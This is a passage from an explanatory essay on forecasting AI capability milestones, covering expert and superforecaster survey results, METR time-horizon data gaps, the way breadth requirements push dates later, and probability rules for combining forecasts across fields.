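Surveys partly fill that gap, because people can give a probability long before the event. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts and superforecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Superforecasters are people who have been unusually accurate at predicting world events, and earlier research found that they stay accurate for years. The panelists take the work seriously, spending a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

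Forecasters have still underestimated AI in the short run. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, based on a survey from late 2025, reports that benchmark results had outpaced most panelists' near-term expectations. In a survey of the panel that opened on 20 April 2026, when METR's longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours. Measured in doublings, almost 90% of the progress that the median expert expected by the end of the year had happened in under three weeks. One model can be an outlier, but the panel has also tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks.

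### How a demand for breadth moves the date

The spring survey also asked about two milestones that differ greatly in breadth. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these medians:

| Milestone | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success on METR's benchmark | 2030 | 2028 |
| AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | 2047 |

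The same panel puts the broad milestone about two decades after the narrow one. Reporting either date as "when experts expect advanced AI" would be misleading without the milestone's definition.

The dates of 2050 and 2047 also assume that the event happens this century, which both groups gave a median probability of 80%. Given that assumption, the experts' median answers put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and three-quarters before 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches one half in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly.

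Some of the two decades comes from requiring AI to reach the standard in "every" occupation. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to reach it in any given occupation around the start of 2030, with a standard deviation of three years, and the dates are independent. For an even chance that AI has reached it in all of 20 occupations, the chance in each one must be almost 97%, which doesn't happen until 2035.

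| Occupations that AI must master | Median date |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2030 |
| 5 | 2033 |
| 20 | 2035 |
| 100 | 2037 |

Breadth alone adds about seven years in this example, where every occupation is equally hard. The rest of the panel's gap must come from occupations that are harder for AI than software, or from the other conditions, which require the AI to do better on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and be on sale.

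The panelists were also predicting when more than half of the panel would agree that such an AI exists, and experts may disagree about that for years after it does. According to updates to *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report that had a similar problem. Critics had pointed out that one result described what panelists expected the panel to say, not how likely they thought the outcome was.

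### What the public record can support

A forecaster who uses several measures will want to know how they relate, for example whether more training compute leads to longer time horizons. Costa tried to answer this but ended up auditing the evidence instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026 and lists 144 dated events, including releases, test results and corrections to tests, each with its source.

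All 35 open-weight models have an estimate of training compute, but none has a METR time horizon. Of the 27 closed models, 26 have a time horizon but 19 have no compute estimate, so only seven systems have both. A statistical program can fill in values that are missing at random, but these are missing because of what companies choose to disclose and what METR chooses to test.

New versions of a test cause a similar problem. Costa compared the horizons of seven models on METR's original tasks with their horizons on the January 2026 suite. One doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. If that ratio held generally, a doubling time of seven months on the old tasks would become 5.8 months on the new ones without any change in the models. With seven models, only a difference of about 25% is easy to detect. Costa estimates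 that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models.

Much of the evidence also comes from METR's time horizon project, which produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit. The results are as concentrated as if they came from 1.85 equally large sources, a figure Costa gets by squaring each source's share, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the total. Three charts drawn from these results could easily share the same errors. The concentration is partly because Costa picked systems for a study of compute and time horizons, and he says the percentages describe his sample and not the whole field.

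Costa then reviewed 56 other sources and sorted their methods into 16 kinds of measurement. Some measure resources, such as training compute and the efficiency of algorithms. Others measure how success changes with the computing budget, how reliable a model is on tasks of different lengths, whether people prefer its answers, how safely it behaves and how it affects productivity in real workplaces. He found that none of them could replace the single number, and he warned against averaging them into one score, because measures such as a company's safety record and its models' ability at mathematics need not rise together.

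His most practical suggestion is to rerun a fixed group of open-weight models whenever a test changes. Their training compute is known and companies can't withdraw them, so the results would connect data on compute to data on capability, and scores on the old version of the test to scores on the new one. He also wants forecasters to freeze their method and check it against past data. Both suggestions are sensible, but the audit doesn't test whether following them would produce more accurate dates.

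### What the extra measures cost

Splitting the data makes each trend less certain. If AI is 50 points from a threshold and gains 10 points a year, give or take 1, it will reach it in 4.5 to 5.6 years. With a quarter of the data, the error in the rate roughly doubles, and the range widens to 4.2–6.3 years. The number of parameters for each benchmark also rises, from two in the ECI to five in the four-axis version.

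One compromise is to move the estimate for each field toward the average across fields. Suppose progress averages 10 points a year across fields, and the rates in individual fields typically differ from that average by about 2. If a forecaster measures 16 in one field, with an error that is also about 2, the best estimate is 13, halfway between the measurement and the average. This works well if most fields improve at similar rates, as METR found for software and computer use, but it would mislead for an exception such as Tesla's self-driving.

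Zhou and colleagues found that 11 broad dimensions, or even the six most informative ones, predicted success about as well as all 18 dimensions plus the rating for guessing.

A bigger danger is that a forecaster with several measures can choose the one that gives the date they prefer. Suppose 16 measures all estimate the same true date, each with an independent error of about two years. On average, the earliest of the 16 forecasts will be three and a half years too early and the latest three and a half years too late, so two people with the same charts could honestly report dates seven years apart. In OpenAI's internal data, the 50% and 80% horizons already give dates 12 years apart, and Naam emphasizes the slower one. The best protection is to choose the measures, the thresholds and the rule for combining them before calculating any dates.

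### Combining the fields

The right rule depends on the event. To automate a job that needs coding, computer use and research judgement, AI must be good enough at all three. A company that plans to close an office once AI can do the work of any two of its three departments needs only two. A regulator who worries about serious harm through hacking, biology or fraud has to act when AI becomes capable of any one of them. The procedure is the same in each case:

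1. List the fields that matter to the event and set a threshold in each, including fields that no benchmark covers.
2. For each field, estimate the probability that AI will reach the threshold by a given year.
3. Decide how many of the fields the event needs. If it needs all of them, it happens on the latest of their dates. If it needs one, it happens on the earliest, and if it needs two, on the second earliest.
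4. Allow for causes that affect every field, such as a shortage of chips.

Suppose the chances of reaching the threshold by the end of 2030 are 80% in field A, 50% in B and 20% in C. If the fields are independent, the chance of reaching it in all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 8%. The chance of reaching it in at least one is 1 − (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8), or 92%.

Progress in different fields usually has shared causes, so a forecaster can work with two scenarios. The chances of AI mastering fields A, B and C are 90%, 70% and 35% if progress is fast, and 70%, 30% and 5% if it is slow. If both scenarios are equally likely, the averages are still 80%, 50% and 20%. In the extreme case, progress in the fields is so closely linked that AI never masters C before B or B before A.

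| The event needs | Independent fields | Fast or slow world | Lockstep |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 8% | 12% | 20% |
| Any two | 50% | 49% | 50% |
| Any one | 92% | 89% | 80% |

The rule matters far more than the assumption about shared causes. Still, forecasters who treat the fields as independent when they aren't will underestimate the chance of an event that needs all of them and overestimate the chance of an event that needs only one.

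For example, in the four-axis index, AI has already passed every human tier on scientific knowledge. The lab's majority runs forecast that it will pass committees of experts on agentic tasks in mid-2027 and top performers on puzzles in mid-2028. An event that requires any one of these has therefore already happened, while one that requires any two is forecast for mid-2027 and one that requires all three for mid-2028. The last date is probably a little early. Both forecasts are medians, so the chance that AI will have passed both thresholds by mid-2028 is below one half unless progress on the two is perfectly correlated.

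None of these rules applies when an event allows strength in one field to make up for weakness in another. The forecaster should then forecast a suitably weighted sum of the scores, as the four-axis equation does for a benchmark.

A forecast also needs a probability for each field without a benchmark, even if it is a guess. Suppose the job also requires working with clients, and the forecaster puts the chance that AI can do this by the end of 2030 at 30%. If the fields are independent, the chance that AI can do all four is 2.4%. Leaving out client work would have given 8%, more than three times as high. For an event that needs only one of the four, including client work raises the chance only from 92% to 94%.
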